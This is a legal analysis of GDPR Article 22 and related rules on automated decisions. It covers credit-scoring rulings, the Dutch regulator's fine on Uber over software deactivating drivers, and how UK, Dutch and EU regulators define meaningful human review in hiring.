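If software refuses everyone who scores below 0.83, the lender is making a solely automated decision. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Because the lender also draws strongly on the agency's score, the agency has made an automated decision too. The lender and the agency each need an exception, and they must each explain their own part to the applicant.

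The lender could use a **referral band**, refusing automatically below 0.75, approving automatically above 0.90 and having employees decide the cases in between. Nothing changes for applicants below 0.75. For those in the band, Article 22 no longer covers the lender's own decision if the review is meaningful, but whether it covers the agency's scoring depends on how the employees use the score. If they refuse nearly everyone below 0.83 and approve nearly everyone above it, they are in effect applying the automatic threshold by hand.

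Even diligent employees will follow the score if they have nothing else to go on. An employee who knows only that an applicant has a calibrated score of 0.80 should refuse, because 80% is below the 83% threshold, and should do the same for every other applicant with that score. Employees need information that the score doesn't contain, such as a new employment contract or proof that a recorded debt belongs to someone else, to have good reason to decide differently. A lender that sends a middle range of applications to staff without such information pays for the review and probably still draws strongly on the score.

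The threshold for granting a loan can make a credit agency's score decisive even when the score is formally only one factor among several. Suppose a lender awards up to 40 points for the agency's score, 35 for income and 25 for low existing debts, and requires 65 points for a loan. An applicant with no points for the agency's score can get at most 60 and will always be refused. If the lender keeps the same weights but lowers the threshold to 55, a good income and low debts can make up for a bad score.

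With the lower pass mark, the agency has a good argument that the lender doesn't draw strongly on its score. This argument doesn't help the lender, because the lender's own decision is still solely automated if its software adds up the points and issues the refusal.

### What "draws strongly" leaves unclear

The Court set no percentage for deciding when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. If a lender refuses 90% of applicants with low scores but also refuses 85% of everyone else, the score makes little difference. Comparing the two refusal rates is therefore more informative than looking at either alone. The comparison can still mislead, because people with low scores often have low incomes too, and a lender that never looked at the score might refuse many of the same people.

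The test also depends on the lender's conduct, which the agency may not know. The same score for the same person could be an automated decision when the agency sends it to a bank with a fixed threshold, but not when it sends it to a credit union that interviews every applicant. An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 would need contracts that restrict how lenders use its scores, and a way to check that they comply. A clause naming the lender as the final decision-maker would offer little protection, since SCHUFA's similar argument failed.

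The ruling's effect is less clear when the same company produces the score and makes the decision. The payment company's fraud team, for example, might draw strongly on a score from its own data scientists. The Court's broad meaning of "decision" could cover this score too, which would make the quality of the later review less important. But the gap that worried the Court doesn't exist here, since the same company holds the formula and deals with the customer. The Article 29 Working Party's older test of meaningful review seems the better guide for in-house scores.

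The next major credit scoring case to reach the Court came from Austria and concerned what an agency has to explain.

### What the applicant must be told

A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a customer's contract, worth 10 euros a month, because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, reports that her credit score was good. She asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" to which Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions. According to the CJEU's press release, an Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had neither provided this information nor sufficiently explained why it couldn't. A second court, responsible for enforcing that decision, then asked what exactly the company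 had to hand over.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that the customer can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and she must be able to tell from it which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

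The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen interprets the judgment as requiring the company to explain specifically how it calculated the person's credit profile. A customer given a leaflet listing "payment history, age of accounts and number of enquiries" would learn only what the agency considers in general. To contest the refusal, she would need to know that an unpaid bill from a previous address had lowered her score.

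Companies can't avoid the duty to explain by declaring the method a trade secret. If Dun & Bradstreet believes an explanation would reveal one, it has to submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the interests in the individual case (MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025)). Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera procedure, meaning the authority or court can examine the material without showing it to the applicant. The CJEU also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally excluded access to trade secrets. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the required information.

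#### Whether the threshold must be disclosed

The Court didn't say whether an applicant can demand to know the threshold. A lender that automatically refuses everyone below a certain score can hardly describe the procedure it "actually applied" without saying that a threshold exists and that applicants below it are refused. It is less clear whether the lender must also disclose the exact number.

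The Austrian case shows why an applicant might want to know the threshold. If the customer's score was good and she was still refused, the operator may have set an unusually high threshold, or the agency may have sent it a different assessment from the one she saw. She would complain to the operator in the first case and to the agency in the second, but she can't tell which case she is in without knowing the threshold.

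A lender has a reason to keep its threshold secret, because a competitor who knew it could use the cost rule to infer how costly the lender expects a default to be. But the explanation the Court suggested would reveal much of this. If a lender rejects an applicant who scored 0.81 and tells her that she would have scored 0.85 and been approved without one missed payment, she knows that the threshold is above 0.81 and no higher than 0.85. A few applicants could narrow the range further by comparing their letters.

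This kind of explanation also needs information from both companies. The agency can calculate how the missed payment affected the score, but it may not know the lender's threshold. The lender knows the threshold but can't recalculate the score. Unless they arrange in advance for one of them to answer the whole question, the applicant gets two incomplete letters. With such an arrangement, a lender could probably comply without stating the threshold, provided the applicant learns how far she was from approval and what would have changed the result.

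### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 would make automatic refusals easier to justify. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects to turning a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and to letting an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

The second change, the new test of necessity, matters more for lenders because it would allow decisions that are hard to defend at present. Under the Commission's text, a bank with enough staff to read every application could still claim that it needs software to refuse people. EDRi argues that this greatly expands the discretion of controllers. The first change replaces a prohibition with three exceptions with a permission under the same three conditions. It allows the same decisions as before, although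 the new wording could influence a court in a doubtful case.

The best argument for the change is that the Working Party's narrow reading of "necessary" leaves little of the contract exception, since a company could have people make almost any decision if it hired enough of them. A 15-minute review by an employee who costs 30 euros an hour adds 7.50 euros to the cost of a phone contract that brings in 10 euros a month. But a person reviewing the Austrian customer's file might have asked why the operator was refusing someone with a good score. The Commission presents the package as technical changes and simplification, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports a complaint by the privacy group noyb that the Commission used a fast track and did not assess the effects on fundamental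 rights.

According to *Datenschutz-Reform*, the Council's first draft, by the Cypriot presidency, would have kept the existing ban. But the April compromise brought back the looser test for contracts. Ambassadors considered a further compromise by the Irish presidency on 7 October but did not adopt it, and they agreed on a negotiating position two weeks later (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

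Summaries of that position by the technology law society SCL and by White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, cover the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies. Neither mentions Article 22, so they don't show whether the April wording survived. If it did, the Council and the Commission largely agree on the contract exception, and any resistance would have to come from Parliament.

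Parliament must work through more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027. The full Parliament may not follow the committees' cautious draft of June. According to noyb, most members of the centre-right European People's Party lean towards looser digital rules, the centre-left wants to keep the current ones, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals.

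## Uber's automatic deactivation of drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the ride-hailing company Uber 824,990,000 euros for letting software block drivers' accounts and telling the drivers too little about it. SCHUFA had argued that its customers made the decisions, but Uber couldn't argue anything similar because it both ran the software and controlled the accounts. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether an Uber employee looked at a driver's file before the driver lost access.

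### What the software did

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software to track drivers' behavior on the road and their customer ratings. Drivers whom the system flagged for suspected fraud temporarily lost access. Reuters, which saw the decision, gives two examples in a report carried by CNA. The system flagged one driver as having taken an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare, and another as having accepted a trip without intending to complete it.

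Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation. If the ratings stayed low, the software closed the account permanently, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. CNIL, the French data protection authority, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in both the fraud and the rating cases.

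Both fraud examples depend on guesses about the driver's intent. Location data can show that a driver left the shortest route, but not that the passenger asked to stop at a pharmacy. A driver who accepts a trip and never completes it may be cheating or have a flat tyre. A reviewer could catch many such false alerts by reading the messages between driver and passenger, or by asking the driver.

The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reported in August that neither the AP nor Uber had published the full decision. The official summaries don't give the rating at which a driver lost access or the number of ratings that counted. Both numbers affect how many drivers lose their accounts by mistake.

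Suppose a platform deactivates drivers whose last 100 ratings average less than 4.6 out of 5. (These figures are invented.) One driver would get 4.7 on average in the long run, and the standard deviation of single ratings, a measure of how widely they vary, is 0.8. The standard deviation of an average of 100 ratings is then

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.08$$

The driver's average will therefore fall below 4.6 about 11% of the time by chance alone. If the platform waits for another 100 ratings and acts only when both averages are below 4.6, the probability that it acts drops to about 1%.

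Uber's software apparently deactivated drivers permanently only if their ratings stayed low, which removes most of the errors due to chance. This doesn't help a driver whom passengers mark down for heavy traffic, high prices or a foreign accent, because those ratings will be just as low in the next batch. Someone would have to read the passengers' comments to notice why the ratings were low.

### The complaint, the findings and the fine

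The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. CNIL received the complaint in 2020 and an addition to it in 2021. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop procedure, one authority leads each cross-border case. The AP led this one because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

The AP found that Uber had violated the ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR. A blocked driver couldn't accept rides or earn anything through the platform, which was enough to count as a significant effect. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a vendor's commentary, notes that the AP didn't say in its announcement whether Uber had invoked any of the exceptions to the ban.

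The contract exception would have been particularly hard to defend for low ratings. Ratings build up over many trips, so an employee has time to read a driver's file before Uber closes the account. Suspected fraud is more urgent, but a fraudulent detour usually costs a passenger a few euros, which Uber can refund the next day.

The AP also found that Uber had violated Article 13, under which a controller must tell people about automated decisions when it collects their data. A driver who doesn't know that software closed the account has little reason to ask for a human review. Kaamel also cites a report by the news service MLex that the AP considered Uber's reasons for the deactivations insufficient, which made the deactivations hard for drivers to challenge.

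The maximum fine was 4% of Uber's worldwide annual turnover, or about 1.78 billion euros based on 2025 turnover of about 44.5 billion. PPC Land, a marketing news site, calculates that the actual fine is about 1.85% of turnover, or 46% of the maximum. According to Kaamel, the AP followed the European authorities' common guidelines on fines, but the steps of its calculation were not public in August. The AP's summary also does not show how much of the fine is for the automated decisions and how much is for the lack of information.

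The only larger GDPR fine is the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. The French drivers' complaint had already led to two other Dutch fines against Uber: 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and 290 million in 2024 for transferring their data to the United States.

### Uber's reply and the appeal

Uber called the fine disproportionate. According to CNA, it said it usually suspended drivers suspected of fraud only briefly and didn't close their accounts permanently without human review. It also disputed the finding on low ratings, saying it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber considered the number of affected drivers small, since 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

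Uber also said that the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to a statement quoted in *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026). The company said its current policies include human review and a chance for drivers to appeal. The AP agrees that the violations have stopped.

News reports differ on whether Uber denies ever having permanently closed accounts through automated systems alone. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, writes that Uber said it "no longer" did this, which suggests that it once did. But "no longer" is a journalist's paraphrase, and Reuters reported "never", so it would be unwise to treat the phrase as an admission.

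Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, it could still lose a case over temporary ones. In its reported statements, Uber didn't deny that software imposed the fraud suspensions, but said they were short. A court may therefore have to decide whether a short suspension affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. A driver who had planned to work that night loses income immediately, unlike most of the payment company's customers after an overnight block. Suspensions that are usually short can also include some long ones. If 95 out of 100 ended within an hour and the other five lasted two weeks, Uber's description would be accurate, but five drivers would have lost half a month's income from the platform.

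Uber's figure of 126 drivers covers a single year and only those who lost their accounts over low ratings. It leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud and everyone to whom Uber gave too little information. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about 6.5 million euros per driver, which therefore overstates the amount per affected driver. The AP hasn't published its own total.

The figure also weakens the argument that Uber needed software to make these decisions. One employee spending an hour on each of the 126 files would finish a year's cases in less than a month. Reviewing drivers who narrowly kept their accounts would take longer, but it would still be a small job for a company with a turnover of billions.

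An appeal is a weaker defence, because the driver has already lost income by the time anyone reviews the complaint. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that a company needs a person who can step in when people feel the result is unfair. That approach fits the more permissive UK rules but doesn't fully answer the objection of the AP, whose deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first.

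Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board said on 8 October that there was no final court decision. Mills & Reeve reported no outcome on 4 November. The case could take years, as Uber is still contesting its fines from 2023 and 2024. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

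Uber also faces claims from drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. A separate Dutch collective action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), alleges that Uber also violates Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each trip and chooses which driver gets it. Adding reviewers would be a much harder solution here, because an employee can read 126 files a year but can't approve every trip while a passenger waits. A court might find that one missed trip has no significant effect, but it would then have to consider how thousands of such choices affect a driver's income.

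### The Amsterdam judgments and symbolic review

Dutch courts had ruled on Uber's deactivations before the AP did. In 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers in the UK, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The court concluded that it could regard the dismissals as solely automated decisions under Article 22, and gave Uber a week to restore the accounts.

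Uber argued before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that employees had been involved in its decisions to deactivate drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the court rejected this defence in April 2023 and found that the human reviews were "only a symbolic act". The court also held that Uber couldn't use trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the algorithm's decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in a case about credit scores two years later.

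In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay the dismissed drivers 584,000 euros in penalties for being slow to provide the information, plus 4,000 euros for each further day it failed to comply (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023)).

The AP found that nobody reviewed the deactivations, whereas the Court of Appeal found that people reviewed them only symbolically. The absence of a reviewer is fairly easy to prove. If the log shows a fraud flag and a blocked account in the same second, no person can have considered the case in between. It is also straightforward to remedy, at least in principle, by having an employee make the decision before the block takes effect.

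Suppose a platform does this and gives two employees, who each work 35 hours, 2,000 fraud flags to review each week. They have about two minutes per flag, which is enough to see that a route was longer than usual but rarely enough to hear the driver's explanation. They will probably confirm almost every flag, and the log will show a person's name beside each decision. For the cost of two salaries, a platform could easily replace the failing that the AP found with the one that the Court of Appeal found. To discover that the review is symbolic, a regulator would have to find out how long each file was open, what the employee could see apart from the flag, and how often anyone overrode the software.

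To overturn the finding on permanent deactivations on appeal, Uber would first have to show that employees reviewed them. The AP could then argue that those reviews had no real influence on the result. The 2023 judgment would support that argument but wouldn't prove it, because that case didn't arise from the French complaint and may have involved different reviews. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) predicts that courts and regulators across the EU will look to the appeal for guidance on when a system's recommendation is in effect the decision.

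### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 to improve conditions for people who work through apps and similar platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and IO+ reported that this was still under way in August. A directive is addressed to member states, so a driver in a dispute with a platform will normally have to rely on the national law that implements it.

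Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, as Kaamel explains. Under the GDPR, Uber can argue that a brief suspension doesn't have a significant effect. That argument would be of little use under Article 10, which covers suspensions whether or not their effect is significant.

One objection to the rule is that some suspensions can't wait. If a passenger reports at two in the morning that a driver is drunk, the platform needs someone on duty who can block the account within minutes. A company of Uber's size can afford a night shift, but a small delivery platform may struggle to. The rule still allows such a platform to use software to rank the most urgent reports first.

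The directive also requires the people who oversee automated decisions to have the competence, training and authority to override them, and it bars platforms from dismissing or otherwise punishing these overseers for doing so. Without that protection, an employee who worries about keeping the job has reason to confirm a driver's suspension in any doubtful case. If the employee lifts the suspension and the driver then cheats a passenger, the mistake is visible and can be traced to the employee, but if the employee wrongly confirms it, the driver leaves the platform and the company may never learn of the mistake.

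Protection from dismissal can't fully correct this, because a manager could still give employees two minutes per file or praise those who clear their queues fastest. The platform would also have to check a sample of confirmed suspensions, so that wrongly confirming one might be noticed too.

Article 11 gives the worker a right to reasons and to a review. In principle, the platform must send a sufficiently precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks of a request. A driver who can't work in the meantime could lose two weeks' income even if the platform meets the deadline and admits its mistake.

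## What data protection regulators require of a human reviewer

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dismissed the human reviews at Uber as symbolic. Since 2025, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Dutch AP and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) have published detailed explanations of what a genuine review involves. Hiring is a good test of these explanations because employers often receive more applications than anyone can comfortably read.

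Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications for 100 trainee jobs, roughly the numbers at a company described in the ICO's *Key findings*. Software first removes 1,000 people who ticked a box saying they have no right to work in the country. It then scores the other 9,000 on how well their written answers fit the job and shows a recruiter 1,000 names in green (the highest scores), 2,000 in amber and 6,000 in red (the lowest). The recruiter reads the green applications carefully, opens some of the amber ones, glances down the list of red names and clicks "reject all".

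### The UK's new articles and the ICO's draft

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making*, a law firm's note (Leiu, 2026). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Employers may now generally make solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards. The old exceptions now apply, in a stricter form, only to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

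The ICO published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice (*AI and recruitment*). The ICO doesn't appear to have published the final version by early December, so the criteria are still provisional. The government confirmed that the ICO would become the Information Commission on 30 September (ICO, *FOI guidance on the public interest test updated following Supreme Court ruling*).

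The first 1,000 rejections need no reviewer under the draft. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the chapter that covers human involvement, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. The right-to-work filter only enforces a rule that a person has already set. A person also set the rule "reject everyone scored red", but those rejections are the system's decisions because the software evaluates people when it scores them, and the threshold only applies the result. Similarly, the ICO treats a lettings platform's refusal of tenants based on their payment behaviour and ratings from landlords as the system's decision, because the refusal depends on an evaluation.

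This reading is narrower than the Article 29 Working Party's, which treated speeding fines based only on camera evidence as automated decisions. Under it, an applicant who ticks the wrong box can ask the company to correct her data, but the new articles give her no right to have a person look at the rejection.

For the other 9,000 applicants, the ICO lists what a reviewer should do and be able to do:

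- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. The recruiter in the example may well have the training, and nobody stops her from moving a red name to the shortlist. But she fails the first and last criteria because she never considers why the software scored those 6,000 people as it did. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes almost the same case, in which a manager was trained to review all scores but only glances at red candidates. The ICO concludes that he rubber-stamped their rejections, which are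 therefore solely automated. The recruiter therefore makes 1,000 human decisions about green candidates and 6,000 automated ones about red candidates in one afternoon, and whether her decisions about amber candidates count as human depends on whether she opened the file.

The company can't make up for this with human work at an earlier stage. If psychologists chose the traits that the software scores highly, they did so long before anyone applied and couldn't influence any particular outcome. Typing an applicant's details into the system doesn't count either. The ICO is firmest about timing. It says a company "must" ensure that the review comes before it applies the decision, but only that it "should" keep a record of how the person took part.

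### What the ICO found at employers

The draft came with evidence that the recruiter's way of working is common. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their software merely supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected the candidates. But the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers, and employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too much on the scores. The ICO concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions without knowing it.

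The employers took part voluntarily, so they were probably more careful than most. The ICO stresses that this was neither an audit nor an investigation. It doesn't say how many employers' reviews failed, and it didn't look at what happened to candidates, so the study can't show how many good applicants the employers lost. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

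The employers hadn't put the required safeguards in place because they believed they only used decision support. Many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, though, which the ICO considers a good basis for the safeguards. It now expects employers either to review every candidate meaningfully or to accept that the decisions are solely automated and apply the safeguards.

The first option takes a lot of time. At 6 minutes per application, one recruiter would need 900 hours, or about 26 weeks, to read all 9,000. The 6,000 red applications alone would take 600 hours.

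Under the second option, the company has to explain each decision, let the applicant respond and contest it, and have a person review it on request. If 5% of the 6,000 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 100 hours. But the company would have to give every rejected applicant specific information about the decision. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), this includes which factors contributed to the decision and whether profiling was involved, so a generic rejection email is not enough. The company must also act on a request without undue delay and within a month, or three months in complex cases. By then it may have filled all 100 jobs, so a successful challenge would do the applicant little good unless the company keeps some places open.

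The ICO wants human involvement to be consistent for all candidates within a hiring stage. This makes it awkward to compromise by rejecting the bottom band automatically and referring the middle band to a human reviewer. The company could perhaps split the process into two stages. Software would reject the red candidates in the first stage, with full safeguards, and a person would read every remaining application in the second. It is unclear from the ICO's published material whether the regulator would accept this.

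### The Dutch questions

The Dutch AP fined Uber for having no human reviewers, but its guidance is meant for organisations that want to include them. It released the final version on 24 July 2025 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025)), after consulting companies, public bodies and researchers on a draft that spring. The draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), offers questions instead of criteria, grouped under people, technology, process and governance. The AP warns that the questions aren't a checklist, because not all of them fit every process.

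**People.** The AP asks whether reviewers have more information than the software, or can get it, and whether they can correct or disregard the software's data. In its view, algorithms reflect general patterns, while people pay attention to individual circumstances. Software can check whether a job applicant has a minimum number of years of experience, but judging the quality of a cover letter generally takes a human reader. The recruiter might notice, for instance, that a candidate scored low because of a two-year gap in her CV, and that her letter explains she was caring for a parent.

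It can be hard for a reviewer to defend this kind of judgment against a number. In one of the AP's examples, an assessor interviews an applicant and concludes that he lacks leadership qualities, but software has given him a 9 for leadership based on his writing style. The assessor starts to doubt her judgment because she can't explain it with the precision of a score. Her judgment may still be better than the software's, but it may also be a prejudice. The AP notes that removing human biases can be an argument for using an algorithm.

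**Technology.** The topics here include automation bias, its opposite (an unreasonable aversion to algorithms), screen design, and how much data the reviewer sees and in what order. The order is easy to change. A recruiter who sees a red label first will probably read the application looking for reasons to reject it. If she reads the application and notes her own view before the label appears, she can compare that view with the label, and her note is a record that she reached it herself.

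**Process and governance.** The AP covers timing, workload, authority and support under process, and implementation, training, testing and monitoring under governance. Pressure from the organisation can undermine all of these. The AP describes an intermediary that assesses insurance claims and tells its staff not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. In hiring, the pressure could come from a limit on the shortlist. If the recruiter may invite only 200 people and already has 1,000 green candidates, she can add a red candidate only by leaving out a green one, which gives her a strong reason not to use the authority she has on paper.

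The AP is less strict about software that only selects cases for a person to examine. In October 2024, it accepted that authorities can select cases by risk without a specific law, provided they have dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses each selected case (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). This works for tax returns because people whom the software doesn't select usually lose nothing. In hiring, the people whom the software leaves out bear the consequences, so an employer that copies the tax model and carefully reviews only the top candidates is reviewing the wrong group.

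Even for tax returns, an authority must be able to prove that the review took place. In a letter of 8 August 2025, the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP, 2025), set the condition that a risk selection may significantly affect someone only after meaningful human intervention. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, reports the AP's concern that people didn't always meaningfully review the selected cases, or that the Belastingdienst couldn't yet demonstrate that they did.

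### The EDPS's four conditions and checklist

The EDPS supervises EU institutions and has no authority over the company in the example. It also doesn't offer its advice as an interpretation of the law. But it goes further than the other two regulators in asking what makes a reviewer effective. In its 2025 report, the EDPS takes four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz and colleagues (2024):

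- The system gives reviewers a way to intervene and override it.
- They have the information they need to understand and evaluate its decisions.
- They have agency, meaning that they are able to override a decision when appropriate.
- They have "fitting intentions", meaning that they actually want to prevent harm and take the interests of those affected seriously.

The first condition can fail if the recruiter can reject 6,000 people with one click but needs a form and a manager's signature to rescue one, because she will then rescue very few. The EDPS illustrates the third condition with the algorithm that standardised UK exam grades in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

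The fourth condition has no counterpart among the ICO's five criteria. The EDPS illustrates it with Robodebt, an Australian system that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data between 2016 and 2019 and often led to debt notices without adequate human oversight. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory stop them, but many processed them without proper review, partly because of targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. Similarly, a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly may have the authority and training the ICO asks for and still never open a red application.

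In May 2026 the EDPS turned its advice into a self-assessment tool, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The EDPS cautions that the tool isn't a formal test of compliance, and gives no evidence of how much each measure helps. Several of the measures would change the recruiter's job considerably.

The reviewer would need the skills listed for her role in a competency matrix, a table that is regularly updated. Her training would include exercises based on known failures of the software, and the company would occasionally test how well she decides without it. The company would also limit her workload per shift. If the limit were 60 applications in a six-hour shift, or 6 minutes each, the 9,000 applications would take 150 shifts.

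The EDPS also wants reviewers to be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a systemic problem. Suppose the recruiter notices that every applicant from one college is marked red. She could move those she has seen to the shortlist, but this wouldn't help applicants whose files she hasn't opened or who are assigned to a colleague. Halting the software would protect all of them until someone finds the cause.

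For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the EDPS recommends that at least two people review the case independently, with a procedure for resolving disagreements. Its examples are disciplinary proceedings and the withdrawal of funds. How much a second reviewer adds depends on how independent the two are. If each overlooks 30% of the software's wrong rejections for unrelated reasons, both overlook only 9%. If both overlook them because they saw the same red label, the figure could stay close to 30%, even with twice the review hours.

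### Where the three approaches differ

The ICO is interpreting a legal test that each decision either passes or fails. The AP helps organisations design a review, and the EDPS lists features that would make it as effective as possible. They overlap a good deal, but they leave different things open:

| | ICO (draft) | AP | EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Competence and training, with clear expectations of reviewers | Competency matrix, exercises with known failures, tests without the software |
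| Authority | Discretion and authority to change the decision | Ways to go against the software and correct its data | Overrides named in the job description, power to halt the system |
| Time | Review before the decision applies, but no workload limit | Timing and workload as separate topics | Maximum workload per shift, no other tasks at the same time |
| Information | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | Also circumstances that the software doesn't consider | Reasons in plain language and confidence scores |
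| Proof | Record of how the person took part | Testing and monitoring | Override logs, samples, planted errors, outside audits |

The ICO's criteria don't cover how long a review should take. If the company gave one recruiter a single 35-hour week for all 9,000 applications, she would have 14 seconds for each. She couldn't consider the relevant data in that time, so the company would still fail the ICO's test. But it might notice only after the rejections had gone out, whereas a workload limit like the EDPS's would expose the problem during planning.

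The regulators' examples also suggest different views on what information a reviewer needs. The ICO considers it a human decision when an HR manager reviews data from a clocking-in system and then warns an employee for repeated lateness. The AP describes a warehouse employee whom software flags as underperforming because he clocked in late. He had a dentist's appointment, which a manager who looks only at the clocking-in data will never discover. The AP's approach is more convincing here, for the same reason that a lender's employees need more than a credit score. But the AP also points out that asking people for additional details can burden them and that the law restricts collecting unnecessary data.

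A one-sentence reason that refers to something in the application would be better evidence of a real review than a reviewer's name in a log. The EDPS adds that a company should reconsider its review procedure whenever it updates the software, since reviewers may have learned to look for errors that the new version no longer makes.

California will soon apply a similar test. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology, businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply by 1 January 2027. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The recruiter would fail the second requirement for the red candidates. Like the AP,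 California doesn't limit the relevant information to the data that the software used.

In the EU, the AI Act adds separate duties for the people who supervise high-risk systems.

### Why checking a sample isn't enough

A company that can't read all 6,000 red applications might read some of them. The EDPS recommends sampling decision logs, for example 10% of them, and including both positive and negative outcomes. Suppose an experienced recruiter rereads 600 randomly chosen red applications and finds that 30 candidates, or 5%, should have gone through. The company can then estimate that the software wrongly rejected about 300 of the 6,000, and the true number is probably between 200 and 400.

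With this information, the company could lower the threshold for the next round, or stop using the software if it considers 300 lost candidates too many. But about 270 of those candidates are among the 5,400 whose applications nobody read, and the company doesn't know which ones they are. Checking a sample shows how often the system makes mistakes but doesn't correct those outside the sample. The ICO rejects spot checks as meaningful involvement because they leave some decisions unchecked.

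If a reviewer reads the sample before the company sends any rejections and can still change the results, those 600 decisions could count as human decisions, but the other 5,400 would still be solely automated. Spot checks also do not satisfy the right to human intervention after a decision, because the ICO describes that intervention as something the applicant initiates.

If the sample turned out badly, the company could go back and read all the remaining red applications. It would be sensible to decide in advance what result would trigger this, such as an error rate above 3%, because a manager who has already seen the result and needs to fill 100 jobs will be tempted to accept it.

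### What an override rate can prove

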